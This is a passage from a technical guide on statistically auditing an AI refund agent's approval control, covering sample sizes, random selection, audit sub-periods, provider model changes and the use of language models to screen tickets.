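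At a 5% tolerable rate and 5% risk, the AICPA's tables give the same two figures, 59 items if the auditor expects no deviations and 93 if the expected rate is about 1%. The sample size rises quickly after that, to 181 for an expected rate of 2% and 361 for 3%, because it takes much more evidence to tell 3% from 5% than to tell 0% from 5%. The AICPA includes the largest sizes only as illustrations and doesn't suggest that testing so many items would be worth the cost.

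The tolerable rate has an even larger effect on the sample size. These figures are for 95% confidence:

| Tolerable rate | Items needed if no deviations are allowed | Items needed if one is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A board that wants assurance that no more than one refund in a thousand lacked approval would therefore have to pay for about 500 hours of reading, and the auditor could not give that assurance if even one of the 2,995 sampled refunds lacked approval. Random sampling by hand is rarely practical for failures that must almost never happen.

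The auditor has to choose between a sample of 59 and a sample of 93 before starting. Extending a sample of 59 to 93 after finding one deviation gives a bad control a second chance to pass. The control then passes if the first 59 items are clean, or if they contain one deviation and the next 34 are clean. With a true deviation rate of 5%, the chance of passing rises to about 7.5%. The AICPA does describe stop-or-go sampling, in which the auditor tests in stages and decides after each one whether to continue, but such a plan needs its own sample sizes and the auditor has to adopt it at the start.

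### What the calculation assumes

The formula comes from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of failures in a fixed number of independent draws. It assumes that each refund either complies or doesn't, that the auditor classifies each one correctly, that every refund has the same chance of selection, and that one draw doesn't affect the next.

The formula works even if R-1 fails at an uneven rate. If approvals broke down for one week in February and worked perfectly otherwise, a random sample from all 12,262 refunds would still support a conclusion about the six months as a whole, but it might not reveal the bad week.

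The assumption about successive draws is never quite true, because the auditor doesn't put a refund back on the list after examining it. The hypergeometric distribution accounts for this. For R-1, with 12,262 refunds, it gives the same sample size of 59. The difference begins to matter when the sample is a large part of the population. At a tolerable rate of 0.1%, the binomial formula gives a sample of 2,995 refunds, nearly a quarter of the list, while the hypergeometric distribution gives about 2,520.

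The AICPA shows how little population size usually matters. For the plan that requires 93 items, the sample sizes are:

| Population | Sample |
|---|---|
| 50 | 45 |
| 100 | 64 |
| 500 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 90 |
| 5,000 | 93 |
| 100,000 | 93 |

A rule such as "test 10% of the refunds" therefore makes little sense. The auditor would have to read 1,226 refunds for R-1, far more than necessary, but only 5 from a population of 50, which is far too few.

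Many controls on agents have small populations. Suppose the retailer reviews an agent's permissions once a week. For weekly controls, the FRC reports that the seven firms set minimum samples of between 4 and 11, close to the AICPA's suggested 5 to 9. But if 3 of the 52 reviews never took place (a deviation rate of 5.8%), a random sample of 9 would miss all three about 56% of the time. To support a 5% deviation rate at 95% confidence, the auditor would need to test 33 of the 52 reviews. Unless there is other good evidence that the reviews took place, it would be simpler to check all 52.

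### Sample sizes in practice

The PCAOB's sampling standard, AS 2315, doesn't prescribe a sample size for controls. It gives an example with a tolerable deviation rate of 5% and a sample of 60. If the auditor finds no deviations, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% may be acceptably low, but if the auditor finds two or more, it may be unacceptably high. The example doesn't cover exactly one deviation. A binomial calculation shows that a control with a true rate of 5% would produce at most one deviation in 60 items about 19% of the time. The standard mentions 5% to 10% as a risk an auditor might consider, so 19% would be too high.

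AS 2315 also gives two examples of tolerable rates. An auditor who plans to rely heavily on a control, and has no other tests of it, might choose 5% or less. An auditor who plans to rely on it less, or who also gets evidence from interviews and observation, might accept 10% or more. R-1's 5% rate matches the first example. The retailer wants a conclusion about R-1 itself, and the random sample has to provide most of the evidence for the rate.

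The large accounting firms often test fewer items than R-1 needs. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the sampling experts at the four largest firms and two other international ones. Five of the six gave figures for tests of controls:

| Firm | Tolerable rate | Confidence level | Deviations the firm plans for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% to 90% | None |
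| 2 | 10% | 90% | None |
| 3 | 6% to 9.5% | 90% | None |
| 4 | 5% to 10% | 90% to 95% | None |
| 6 | 6% to 10% | 90% to 95% | None or one |

Christensen and colleagues calculate that these policies lead to samples of 22 to 59 items. That range leaves out the lowest confidence level in the table, 60%, at which the formula gives a sample of 9 for a 10% tolerable rate.

These firms were auditing accounts, where a test of a control is one of several sources of evidence, and Christensen and colleagues caution that a comparison of sample sizes is incomplete unless we know what else the auditors did. An auditor who copied a sample of 22 for R-1 could say with 90% confidence only that no more than 10% of the refunds, or 1,226, lacked a valid approval. That limit is twice the number the board agreed to tolerate.

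The FRC found an even wider range. For controls that operate many times a day, the seven firms' samples ran from 10 to 60 items when they planned for no deviations, although they seldom used the smallest or the largest. Two firms let their teams plan for one deviation by testing 40 items instead of 25. Most of the firms based their sample sizes on the AICPA's guide, sometimes with another statistical model, but one firm's sizes had no statistical basis.

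Firms also disagree about what to do after finding a deviation. Two firms surveyed by Christensen and colleagues said that a team could double the sample and accept the control if it found no more deviations. Another said that it typically didn't extend samples because the team would probably find more deviations. Under the doubling rule, an auditor of R-1 who tested 59 refunds, and another 59 if the first sample contained one deviation, would have about a 5.6% chance of passing a control with a 5% deviation rate. That is close to the intended 5%, but the auditor should state the rule in the plan instead of adopting it after finding a deviation.

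ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, also has a sampling guideline, number 2208, which it updated in February 2026 with the fifth edition of its IT Audit Framework. The guideline covers how to design and select samples and evaluate the results. ISACA says the new version better reflects data-driven and technology-enabled sampling, but its announcement gives no sample sizes. The guideline is free, so an auditor who follows ISACA's framework can check the plan for R-1 against it.

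### When failures come in clusters

An agent may make many tool calls in one session, such as a conversation with a customer. Calls in the same session tend to fail together. For example, if the harness loses its connection to the ticket system when a session starts, every later call in that session may go ahead without approval.

To judge one call, the auditor often has to read the whole session, so picking sessions at random and testing every call in them saves reading. But ten calls from one session provide much less information than ten calls from ten different sessions, because once the auditor has found one unapproved call in a session, finding nine more adds little.

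Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the estimated rate. If every session has *m* calls and the auditor tests all of them, then:

> design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between calls in the same session. If it is 0, knowing that one call failed doesn't help predict whether the others did, and the design effect is 1. If it is 1, all the calls in a session comply or fail together, so ten calls give no more information than one. With 10 calls a session and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. A sample of 93 calls gives about as much information as 93 / 3.7 = 25 independent calls. To match 93 independent calls, the auditor would need about 344 calls, or 35 sessions.

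Audit guidance has little on this. The AICPA only names cluster sampling and leaves its design to technical books on statistics. It does warn about block samples, which consist of consecutive transactions. In its example, an auditor tests every payment voucher from three days of the year. Even though there may be hundreds of vouchers, the AICPA counts this as a sample of 3 days out of 250, which is generally too few to support a conclusion. An auditor of R-1 could make the same mistake. The agent paid about 68 refunds a day above $500, so two days would supply more than 93. If the regular supervisor was on duty both days, the auditor would learn nothing about how R-1 worked when she was away.

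The simplest solution is to draw individual refunds from the whole list. Some of the 93 would still share a day by chance, but the auditor would have drawn each one separately, so the design effect would be 1 even if failures came in clusters. If the auditor has to read whole sessions anyway, the session can be the unit of the test instead. The auditor then draws 59 or 93 sessions and counts a session as a deviation if any call in it broke the rule. This supports a conclusion about the proportion of sessions with a failure, and the criteria have to be written in those terms.

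### Drawing the sample so that others can repeat it

The auditor freezes the population before drawing the sample. If the retailer could still change the list, someone who knew which refunds the auditor had picked could remove the problematic ones.

The tickets need the same protection, so the auditor obtains a copy of all the tickets and their edit histories before the draw. Otherwise, staff who learned that the auditor had selected a $742 refund from March could add the missing approval to its ticket before the auditor saw it.

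A computer's random number generator starts from a number called a seed. With the same seed, list and software, it always produces the same selection, so another person can repeat the draw exactly. For R-1, the auditor would:

1. Sort the 12,262 refunds by the processor's reference number, number them from 1 to 12,262, and record the file's hash.
2. Obtain a seed by a method agreed in advance.
3. Use the seed to generate random numbers in the range, ignoring repeats, and keep them in the order in which they appear.
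4. Take the refunds that match the first 93 numbers, and hold another 20 or so in reserve.
5. Record the seed, the name and version of the software, and the selected reference numbers.

If the auditor has divided the list into groups, steps 3 and 4 apply to each group separately. The software version matters because the same seed can produce different numbers in a later release.

Recording the seed makes the sample reproducible, but it doesn't prove that the draw was fair. An auditor could try fifty seeds and record only the one that selected the tickets with the fewest problems. The method for choosing the seed should therefore leave nobody any discretion. For example, the auditor could roll dice in front of a member of the board committee, or use the winning numbers from a named public lottery held after the list was frozen.

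The auditor uses the reserve numbers to replace refunds that turn out not to belong in the population. Suppose the processor's records show that a person used the agent's credential to send one of the 93 refunds. R-1 doesn't apply to that refund, so the auditor replaces it with the refund at the next reserve number. The AICPA gives the same advice for cancelled vouchers. The auditor first confirms that the voucher was cancelled and doesn't hide a deviation, then takes replacements in the order the numbers were generated.

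Auditors can also use systematic selection, picking a random starting point and then taking refunds at a fixed interval. An interval of about 131 would draw 93 refunds from 12,262. The method is easy to explain, but it can produce an unrepresentative sample if the list has a regular pattern. The AICPA describes a construction payroll that lists each crew leader followed by nine workers. Depending on the starting point, taking every tenth name selects either all the crew leaders or none. An agent log has the same problem if every session has ten calls and the last is always the payment.

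### Haphazard picking and substitutes

In haphazard selection, the auditor picks items without a fixed method while trying to avoid conscious bias. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version of the international sampling standard, allows this, but not for statistical sampling, which requires both random selection and the use of probability theory to evaluate the results. The calculation that leads to 59 or 93 depends on knowing each refund's chance of selection, and that chance is unknown when an auditor scrolls through a list and stops at a line.

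Even careful people pick some items more often than others. In *The effectiveness of increasing sample size*, Hall, Herron and colleagues asked 142 accounting students to choose haphazard samples from two simulated populations, inventory bins and vouchers. An item's size and position affected how often the students picked it. Larger samples were about as skewed as smaller ones, although some experts had recommended enlarging haphazard samples by up to 100% to compensate for this bias. An auditor who tends to overlook the refunds at the bottom of each screen will still tend to overlook them when picking twice as many items.

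Despite this, five of the six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed allowed haphazard selection for tests of controls, and only one of the five required a larger sample when auditors used it. The FRC found audit files in which the sample-size calculator showed "Random" although the team had picked the items haphazardly. The FRC accepts that haphazard selection is sometimes the best available method, such as when auditors pick goods from a warehouse floor to check against the stock records. Drawing a random sample from a spreadsheet of refunds takes a few minutes, so auditors have little reason to select refunds haphazardly.

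Letting the audited team supply the items can be worse. Suppose 10% of refunds had no approval, so a random sample of 93 would contain about nine of them. The auditor sends the refund desk the 93 reference numbers and asks for the tickets. The staff can't find nine of the tickets, so they send nine others from the same weeks. The auditor now has 93 complete tickets and no deviations. This can happen without anyone lying, because staff need substitutes only for the refunds that have no tickets.

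The auditor should therefore look up the tickets directly in the copy obtained before the draw, and keep every selected refund to which R-1 applies. The auditor can't use a reserve number to replace a refund just because its ticket is missing. Under AS 2315, an auditor who can't test a selected item ordinarily counts it as a deviation and considers why the evidence is missing. For R-1, the worksheet already states how undecidable refunds count towards the 5% rate, so the auditor doesn't have to decide this after finding that nine tickets are missing.

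## Testing whether controls operated across the whole period

A random sample from the full list can include refunds from any day between January and June. R-1 may have worked differently on some of those days, because the retailer could have changed the agent's model, instructions or approvers at any time. The auditor has to find these changes before drawing the sample, since they may need separate samples of the refunds before and after a major change.

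### A conclusion at a date and a conclusion over a period

A Type 1 SOC 2 report assesses only the design of the controls on a single date, according to KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*. A Type 2 report covers a period, commonly 12 months, though it can run from six to 18, according to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*. For example, ANS Group's *ANS 2025 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2025) covers the company's security controls from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025.

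A report that covers only a control's design gives no evidence that the control operated. The PCAOB states this in AS 2201, where it explains how far an auditor can rely on reports about a company's service providers.

An auditor giving an opinion on a listed company's controls at year-end needs evidence that they worked for long enough beforehand, though not necessarily for the full year. An auditor who relies on a control when auditing the year's accounts needs evidence for the whole period in which they rely on it. R-1's criteria cover every refund from 1 January to 30 June, so the auditor needs evidence for all six months.

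The retailer may offer a screenshot from July that shows the approval step switched on. That doesn't show whether the step was on throughout March, when someone could have switched it off for two weeks. Even a screenshot from March would show only the setting. In the email case from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's configuration includes an approval step, but the configuration can't settle the claim about March because it doesn't record any emails.

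A history of the settings is more useful, provided it goes back far enough. A "last modified" date of 3 February shows that nobody has changed the setting since then, but not what it was in January.

### Building a timeline of changes

The auditor lists everything that could affect how R-1 works and looks for a dated history of each item.

| What can change | How a change could affect R-1 | Where to find its history |
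|---|---|---|
| Model version | The new model may misread a supervisor's reply | Agent settings, the provider's responses |
| System prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) | An edit may remove the instruction to ask for approval | Saved versions of the prompt |
| Tool definitions (what each tool does and which values it accepts) | A new refund tool may have no approval step | Code repository, deployment history |
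| Permissions | The agent may gain a way to pay that bypasses approval | Access logs at the retailer and the processor |
| Filter thresholds | The harness may start asking for approval at $750 instead of $500 | Settings history |
| Approvers | Someone who has left the refund desk may still be able to approve | Dated copies of the list of approvers |

AIUC has a longer list of changes that should lead a company to reassess an agent, including changes to its data sources, memory, monitoring and scale of use. A change in scale is easy to overlook because it can happen without anyone changing the software. If a spring sale doubles the number of refunds, the same supervisors have half as much time for each one.

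For each change, the auditor records when it took effect, who made it and which record shows it. Comparing totals can reveal gaps in this history. If the retailer had 14 approvers on 1 January, added three and removed two, it should have had 15 on 30 June. If the list for that day has 16 names, the history is missing a change.

Companies often release an update gradually, so the auditor can't always tell from a refund's date which version issued it. For a week, the new version might handle only a tenth of conversations. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the record of each run identify the model, the tool definitions and the controls in force. With those details, the auditor can sort refunds by version and check that the agent in use was the one the retailer had documented.

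### Changes made by the model's provider

When another company hosts the model, its changes won't appear in the retailer's deployment history, so the auditor looks for them in other ways.

The auditor can start with the model name in the provider's responses, if the harness logs it. A new name in mid-March is good evidence of a change, but an unchanged name is weaker evidence that nothing changed. A general name such as "latest" can refer to different models over time, and the provider may adjust a filter around the model without changing the name.

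The auditor also reads the provider's notices and checks whether the contract requires the provider to announce changes. The PCAOB suggests asking managers about other signs that a service provider's controls have changed, such as new contract terms, different contacts, errors, or differences in the data the company receives. For a model provider, a similar sign might be an unexplained change in the format of the model's responses.

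Repeated testing can detect some changes that the provider doesn't announce. Suppose the retailer sends the same 50 refund requests to a test copy of the agent every week, and the agent normally fails to ask for approval in 1% of cases. The retailer investigates whenever it sees two or more failures. If a change raised the failure rate to 10%, a single week's test would detect it about 97% of the time. If the rate rose only to 3%, the test would detect it less than half the time. The test would also raise false alarms in about 9% of weeks, or two or three over six months.

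The retailer has to start these tests before the period begins, because nobody can test March's model in July unless the provider still offers it. If the retailer has no such tests, notices or version names, the auditor marks the provider's changes as unknown on the timeline and says so in the report. A random sample of refunds can still support a conclusion about the overall deviation rate, whichever models were running, but a challenge test from May applies only to the model running that day.

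### Deciding when a new sub-period starts

A sub-period is a part of the audit period for which the auditor reaches a separate conclusion. The auditor should start a new sub-period when a change could make unapproved refunds noticeably more or less common and the report's readers need to know the rates before and after the change.

In the refund case, the retailer installed an update on 1 April that changed how the agent asks for approval. Of the 12,262 refunds, 7,000 came before the update and 5,262 after it. The auditor draws 93 from each group, the sample size that allows one deviation, and applies the 5% tolerable rate to each group separately.

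Without the split, good results in the first quarter could hide bad ones in the second. Suppose the deviation rate were 1% before the update and 10% after it. There would be 70 unapproved refunds in the first group and 526 in the second, for a total of 596, or 4.9% of the 12,262. R-1 would meet the criterion for the six months as a whole, even though one refund in ten had lacked approval since April. The overall rate would mislead the board, which wants to know whether it can trust the agent it has now.

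A single sample of 93 refunds could not support separate conclusions about the periods before and after the April update. Divided in proportion, it would include about 53 refunds from before the update and 40 from after it. Even if all 40 had valid approvals, the deviation rate since the update could be as high as 7.2% at 95% confidence.

The second sample adds about 15.5 hours of reading at ten minutes a ticket. Population size hardly affects sample size, so half as many refunds still require a sample of nearly the same size. If the retailer updated the agent at the start of every month and the auditor treated each month as a sub-period, the auditor would have to read 558 refunds, which would take 93 hours.

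Splitting the period also makes it harder for a good control to pass every test. A control that works 99% of the time has about a 76% chance of passing one test of 93 refunds, but only a 58% chance of passing two such tests and a 20% chance of passing all six. The auditor should explain this to the board when they agree on the sub-periods, since one failure in six tests may be due to chance.

The auditor can often avoid splitting the period. If the payment system itself blocks unapproved refunds above $500, a new model can't bypass that check, so changing the model doesn't require a new sub-period. A new customer greeting doesn't require one either. If the board only wants the rate for the full six months, one random sample is enough, however often the agent changed.

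The auditor sets the sub-periods and records them in the worksheet before drawing the samples, so that nobody can choose the boundary to suit the results.

### Controls that operate rarely or not at all

Suppose the retailer reviews its list of approvers once a month. There should be six reviews in the period, and the auditor can check all of them. A percentage is a poor criterion here because one missed review is a deviation rate of 17%, so a 5% limit would allow none. The criteria would be clearer if they stated how many missed reviews are acceptable.

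The June review might take place in the first week of July, so the auditor has to wait for it. The PCAOB notes the same problem with controls over year-end accounts, because they usually operate after the year has ended.

Some controls operate only when something goes wrong. For example, a rule may require a manager to investigate, within two days, any refund sent to the wrong customer. To test this rule, the auditor first finds the misdirected refunds from customer complaints and the processor's records, not from the manager's own list of investigations.

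A control may never have been needed during the period. For example, the retailer might require a second approver for refunds above $50,000, and the processor's complete records might show no refunds of that size. The auditor should then report that the control had no occasion to operate, because "no exceptions found" would suggest that the auditor had tested it in use. The auditor can still assess the control's design and run a challenge test, but a successful test shows only that the control could work on the day of the test.

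When a control seems to have had no occasion to operate during the period, the auditor has to confirm that independently. If the retailer has no record of any misdirected refunds, there may have been none, or nobody may have recorded them. If nobody recorded them, the auditor should report a gap in the evidence.

### Repairs and outages

Suppose the retailer discovers on 15 May that the agent's weekend refunds skip the approval step, and fixes this the same day. An auditor reporting on the controls as they stood on 30 June could focus on the repaired step. The PCAOB allows an auditor with a similar task to leave the old control untested if the new one meets the same objective and has run long enough to test. But an auditor reporting on the whole period from January to June has to test both, because the repair did not correct the weekend refunds already paid.

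The PCAOB requires a repaired control to operate long enough for the auditor to assess its design and operation, but it sets no minimum number of days. For R-1, the number of refunds is rarely the obstacle, since there are more than 93 in two days. However, testing only two weekdays would not reveal a weekend fault. The repaired control has to operate under the conditions in which it previously failed and those that strain it, such as a month-end rush or a supervisor's holiday. A reasonable minimum for R-1 might be four weeks that include a month-end, and the auditor should set it before seeing any results.

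A monthly control needs much longer. If the retailer repaired its review of approvers in early May, the review would operate only twice by the end of June. The auditor could say that it worked both times, but this would be weak evidence that the repair will last, because a control that failed half the time would still work twice in a row 25% of the time.

An outage can affect the control, its records or the agent, and each has a different effect on the audit:

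- If the approval system goes down and the agent keeps paying, every refund above $500 without a valid approval is a deviation. An outage does not excuse it unless the criteria do.
- If the system loses its records, the affected refunds may be undecidable.
- If the agent goes down, it pays no refunds, and R-1 has no occasion to operate. Staff may pay refunds by hand in the meantime, but R-1 does not cover those.

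Random samples often miss short outages. If the approval system failed for six hours in February and the agent paid 20 refunds above $500 during that time, the first sample of 93 would have about a 77% chance of including none of them. Since the timeline shows when the outage happened, the auditor can examine all 20 refunds and report the results separately. Those refunds also stay in the list used for random sampling, so that the sample still represents all 7,000 refunds.

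Staff may have a fallback for outages, such as approving refunds by email. The auditor obtains those emails directly from the mail system and checks them against the same five attributes.

### Testing before the period ends

Auditors often start testing before the period ends so that they can report soon after it does. In the refund case, the first sub-period ends on 31 March, so the auditor can draw and read its 93 refunds in April. The auditor has to wait until July to draw the second sample, because drawing it at the end of May would give the June refunds, about a third of the sub-period, no chance of selection. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, the auditor should ideally use a method that can select items from the entire period.

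AS 2201 requires an auditor who has tested a control at an interim date to decide what further evidence is needed for the remaining months. This depends on the control's risk and earlier test results, the strength of the interim evidence, the time remaining, and whether anything significant may have changed. If the risk is low, asking staff may be enough. But the standard allows this for an opinion on controls at a single date, and asking staff would be weak evidence for a claim about every refund in June.

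If the auditor has to read some of the second sample early, the plan can set aside a share of the sample for each month. Two-thirds of the 93 refunds would come from April and May, and the rest from June once the list is complete. The number of refunds won't be exactly equal each month, so the auditor adjusts the last share or weights the results. The auditor should not tell staff which months are finished, because they may take less care once they think the testing is over.

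Changes after 30 June don't affect the conclusion about the period, but they may affect how readers use it. If the retailer replaced the approval step on 10 July, a board member reading the report in August might assume the conclusion applies to the new step. The auditor therefore asks about later changes before signing the report and mentions any important ones in it.

### Relying on an earlier test of an automated control

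An auditor may not have to repeat every test the following year. AS 2201 allows benchmarking for entirely automated controls, because human lapses generally don't affect them. The auditor tests the control once to set a baseline, and can conclude in a later year that it is still effective without repeating the specific tests. To do this, the auditor must verify that the control has not changed since the baseline. The company's controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must also be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them.

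Benchmarking is safer when the control corresponds to a defined program, the software rarely changes, and there is a reliable record of when the company last compiled the programs in use. The retailer's $5,000 refund limit fits this description well, but a content filter that uses a hosted model usually doesn't:

| What the auditor needs | $5,000 limit in the payment system | Filter that uses a hosted model |
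|---|---|---|
| A defined program to examine | The code and the setting for the limit | A prompt, and a model that the auditor can't inspect |
| Evidence of no change | Deployment and settings histories | A version name, which may not reflect every change |
| Effective controls over changes | The retailer's own, which the auditor can test | Mostly the provider's |
| A baseline that still applies | The same result for the same input | A failure rate, which may differ for new kinds of requests |

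The PCAOB says benchmarking can work especially well for purchased software whose vendor doesn't let customers modify the source code. The retailer can't modify a hosted model either, but the provider can replace it at any time, while purchased software on the retailer's own computers normally stays the same until someone installs an update.

A retailer that ran a model on its own hardware would come closer to meeting the conditions. It could use a hash to show that the model file had not changed, and keep similar evidence for the prompt and settings. A hosted model might also qualify if the provider committed to a fixed version and an independent auditor had tested the provider's change controls. If that auditor's report covered the same months as ANS Group's, its coverage would end five months before the refund period began, and the PCAOB expects further work when there is a significant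 gap.

Even a reliable baseline needs renewing eventually, and how soon depends partly on how much harm an error would cause. Auditors can't use benchmarking for R-1 because people carry out that control.

### Annual, quarterly and continuous testing

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* calls for an independent audit of application controls at least once every 12 months. An annual audit can cover the whole year if the auditor samples from all of it, but the company may not hear about a fault that occurs in January until the following year. If the auditor tests the system on only one day, the audit will miss most faults that occur during the year.

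Under AIUC-1, a company has to undergo quarterly technical tests to keep its 12-month certificate valid, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Outside experts have to test the agent's tool calls, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test.

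Quarterly tests can still miss short failures. If each test takes one day and a fault lasts two weeks, the chance that a test falls during the fault is 14 in 91, or about 15%. With one test a year, it is about 4%. These figures assume that the fault occurs at a random time and that any test run during the fault would detect it. A company that knows the test dates can also prepare for them, which is one reason the PCAOB tells auditors to vary the timing and type of their tests from year to year.

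The first AIUC-1 tests also take place after the company has fixed known problems. According to Schellman, AIUC's team looks for gaps, helps the company close them, and then runs the technical tests before the audit. Good results are therefore evidence of how the agent works after the repairs, not before them.

*Innovating Audit for an Innovative World* (Scarpino, Grillaert and colleagues, 2025) argues for continuous auditing because the next software update may bypass a control that works today. Software that checked each refund as the agent paid it could detect a two-week fault on its first day. But the article doesn't measure how many failures such systems catch or miss.

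Continuous monitoring detects only the failures its rules cover. A monitor that reads the agent log will miss a payment that the harness never logged. A monitor may also stop working or lose a rule in an update, so the auditor has to include it in the timeline and check that it ran every day. If the retailer operates the monitor, it is another of the retailer's controls, and someone independent still has to test it.

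Testing after each important change can fill some of the gaps between scheduled audits. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends assessments after significant changes as well as regular audits. AIUC generally prefers to retest only the affected parts, provided the company can show that the change did not affect the rest. If the retailer had checked every refund above $500 for the first few days after the 1 April update, it might have caught an approval fault in the first week of April, three months before the auditor drew the second sample.

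## Using software and AI models to examine every item

A program can check all 12,400 refunds in seconds if the criterion is an exact match between recorded values. R-1 can't be checked this way, because a person has to find and read each ticket. But suppose the retailer also requires every refund to go back to the card that paid for the order. The order system stores a reference number for the original card, and the processor stores one for the card that received the refund, so the program only has to compare the two.

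Examining every item removes sampling risk. If 37 of 12,400 refunds went to a different card, the deviation rate is 0.3%, and the auditor doesn't need to state a confidence level. The program also lists all 37 refunds, while a random sample of 93 would miss nearly all of them.

Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, AS 2315, auditors weigh the cost and time of examining all the data against the harm that a wrong conclusion could do. For an exact match, most of the work is writing and checking the program. That may take less time than reading 93 tickets, in which case sampling is hard to justify.

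The retailer could make R-1 testable in the same way. The agent would have to send the ticket number to the processor with each payment, and the ticket would need separate fields for the approver, time, order, payee and amount. A program could then check all five attributes for every refund. This would help only in the next period, because the payments from January to June have no ticket numbers.

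### Errors that remain after testing everything

Auditors who test every item may still choose an unsuitable procedure or fail to recognise an error in a document they have examined, according to paragraph .11 of the PCAOB's AS 2315.

A program may apply the wrong rule. If it treats two blank fields as a match, it will pass a refund for which neither system recorded a card. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes an example from Certisyn, a company that monitors public web pages. Of 298 pages whose content changed between observations, 294 kept the same length, so a program that compared lengths would have missed almost every change.

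The data may also be wrong or incomplete. If the order system overwrites the original card when a customer adds a new one, a refund to the new card will look correct because the system records it as the original. Certisyn excluded 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page at each one. For 74 of them, the software had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read.

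Finally, the data may be missing items. If the auditor ran the card comparison on the agent log, the program would not examine the 98 refunds that the log omits.

Before relying on the program, the auditor should run it on invented refunds for which the correct result is known, including some with blank fields and one to the wrong card. A person should also check some of the real refunds that the program passed.

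An amended version of paragraph .11 takes effect on 15 December 2026. The PCAOB adopted the amendment together with QC 1000, a new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work, including their use of technology. *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission approved later changes to QC 1000 on 2 November without moving the date. An auditor who cites paragraph .11 should therefore specify the version.

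### Investigating the items that software flags

The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) cover technology-assisted analysis, the use of software to analyse a company's electronic records. They added paragraph .10A to AS 1105, so the same effective date applies. Their rules on flagged items concern tests of amounts in accounts, not tests of controls, so the analogy with R-1 is looser here. The amendments don't deal specifically with AI.

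Under paragraph .49 of AS 2301, an auditor who investigates flagged items should determine whether the items, individually or together, indicate errors in the accounts or weaknesses in the company's controls. One of the 37 refunds might be explained by a customer closing an old card, while 20 might come from the same faulty refund tool. The auditor can sometimes investigate such a group together. In the PCAOB's example, many payments differ from their invoices only because of exchange rates that the contracts allow for. Grouping may not be appropriate if the items are unrelated.

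An analysis can flag hundreds of items, and some commenters asked whether auditors could examine just a sample of them. The PCAOB let the auditor decide how many to examine, provided that the evidence is sufficient for the purpose of the test.

Under paragraph .50, an auditor who tests only specific items should also determine whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items contain a material error. If there is, the auditor has to test for it.

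Commenters also asked whether testing every item is enough when the test flags nothing. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer because circumstances vary. For example, an auditor who uses the company's own records to match every quantity invoiced with the quantity shipped may still need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as customers' purchase orders. The PCAOB's inspectors had already found auditors who broke its rules on checking company data or evaluating flagged items.

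An auditor who uses one analysis for two purposes has to achieve both. A chart of refunds by hour might reveal a risk at night, but it wouldn't show whether anyone approved those refunds.

### Using a language model to read tickets

R-1 requires someone to read the tickets, and a language model could read all of them. It will also make mistakes, so the auditor has to measure how often it does. The work has five steps:

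1. Fix the instructions. The auditor writes a prompt containing R-1's five attributes and the agreed examples, and tries it on tickets from before the audit period. The auditor then records the prompt, the model version and the settings. The model answers "complies", "deviates" or "cannot tell", and either of the last two counts as a flag.
2. Label a validation sample. The auditor draws refunds at random from the whole list, and people judge them without seeing the model's answers.
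3. Measure the model's sensitivity, the share of real deviations that it flags, and its specificity, the share of compliant refunds that it leaves unflagged.
4. Run the model on every refund, and correct the flagged share for both kinds of error.
5. Have people review the flagged refunds and a random sample of the unflagged ones.

The validation sample has to include refunds that the model did not flag, because otherwise it can't reveal deviations the model missed. If the auditor changes the prompt to fix mistakes the model made on the validation sample, they need a fresh sample to test it, because the revised prompt might work well only on the tickets that led to the changes.

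The people who label the sample can be wrong too. Suppose a ticket names order 48813 and the payment was for order 48831. If both the model and the person labeling the ticket overlook the difference, the auditor will count the refund as compliant, and the model's measured sensitivity will be too high.

In a review cited by Ghanem and Al-Bander, the FRC found that none of the six largest UK audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

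### Correcting the flagged rate

In a separate hypothetical, with figures that are not results from the R-1 audit, a model reads the tickets for 12,262 refunds and flags 3% of them, or 368. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 98%. The deviation rate is not 3%, because some flags are false and the model missed some deviations. If *d* is the true deviation rate, then:

> flagged share = sensitivity × *d* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *d*)

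Solving for *d* gives:

> *d* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78, or 1.28%. That is about 157 deviations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations | 126 | 31 | 157 |
| Compliant refunds | 242 | 11,863 | 12,105 |
| Total | 368 | 11,894 | 12,262 |

About two in three flags are false, even though the model correctly classifies 98% of the compliant refunds. Compliant refunds are so common that the 2% it wrongly flags outnumber the real deviations. An auditor who treated every flag as a deviation would report more than twice the true number. If the auditor read only the flagged tickets, they would find 126 deviations and miss the 31 that the model didn't flag.

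### How uncertainty in the error rates affects the result

The corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 99% instead of 98%, the formula would give 2.5%, or 310 deviations. At 97%, it would give zero, because false flags alone would account for all 368 flags. Sensitivity has less effect here. A sensitivity of 70% would give 180 deviations, and 90% would give 139.

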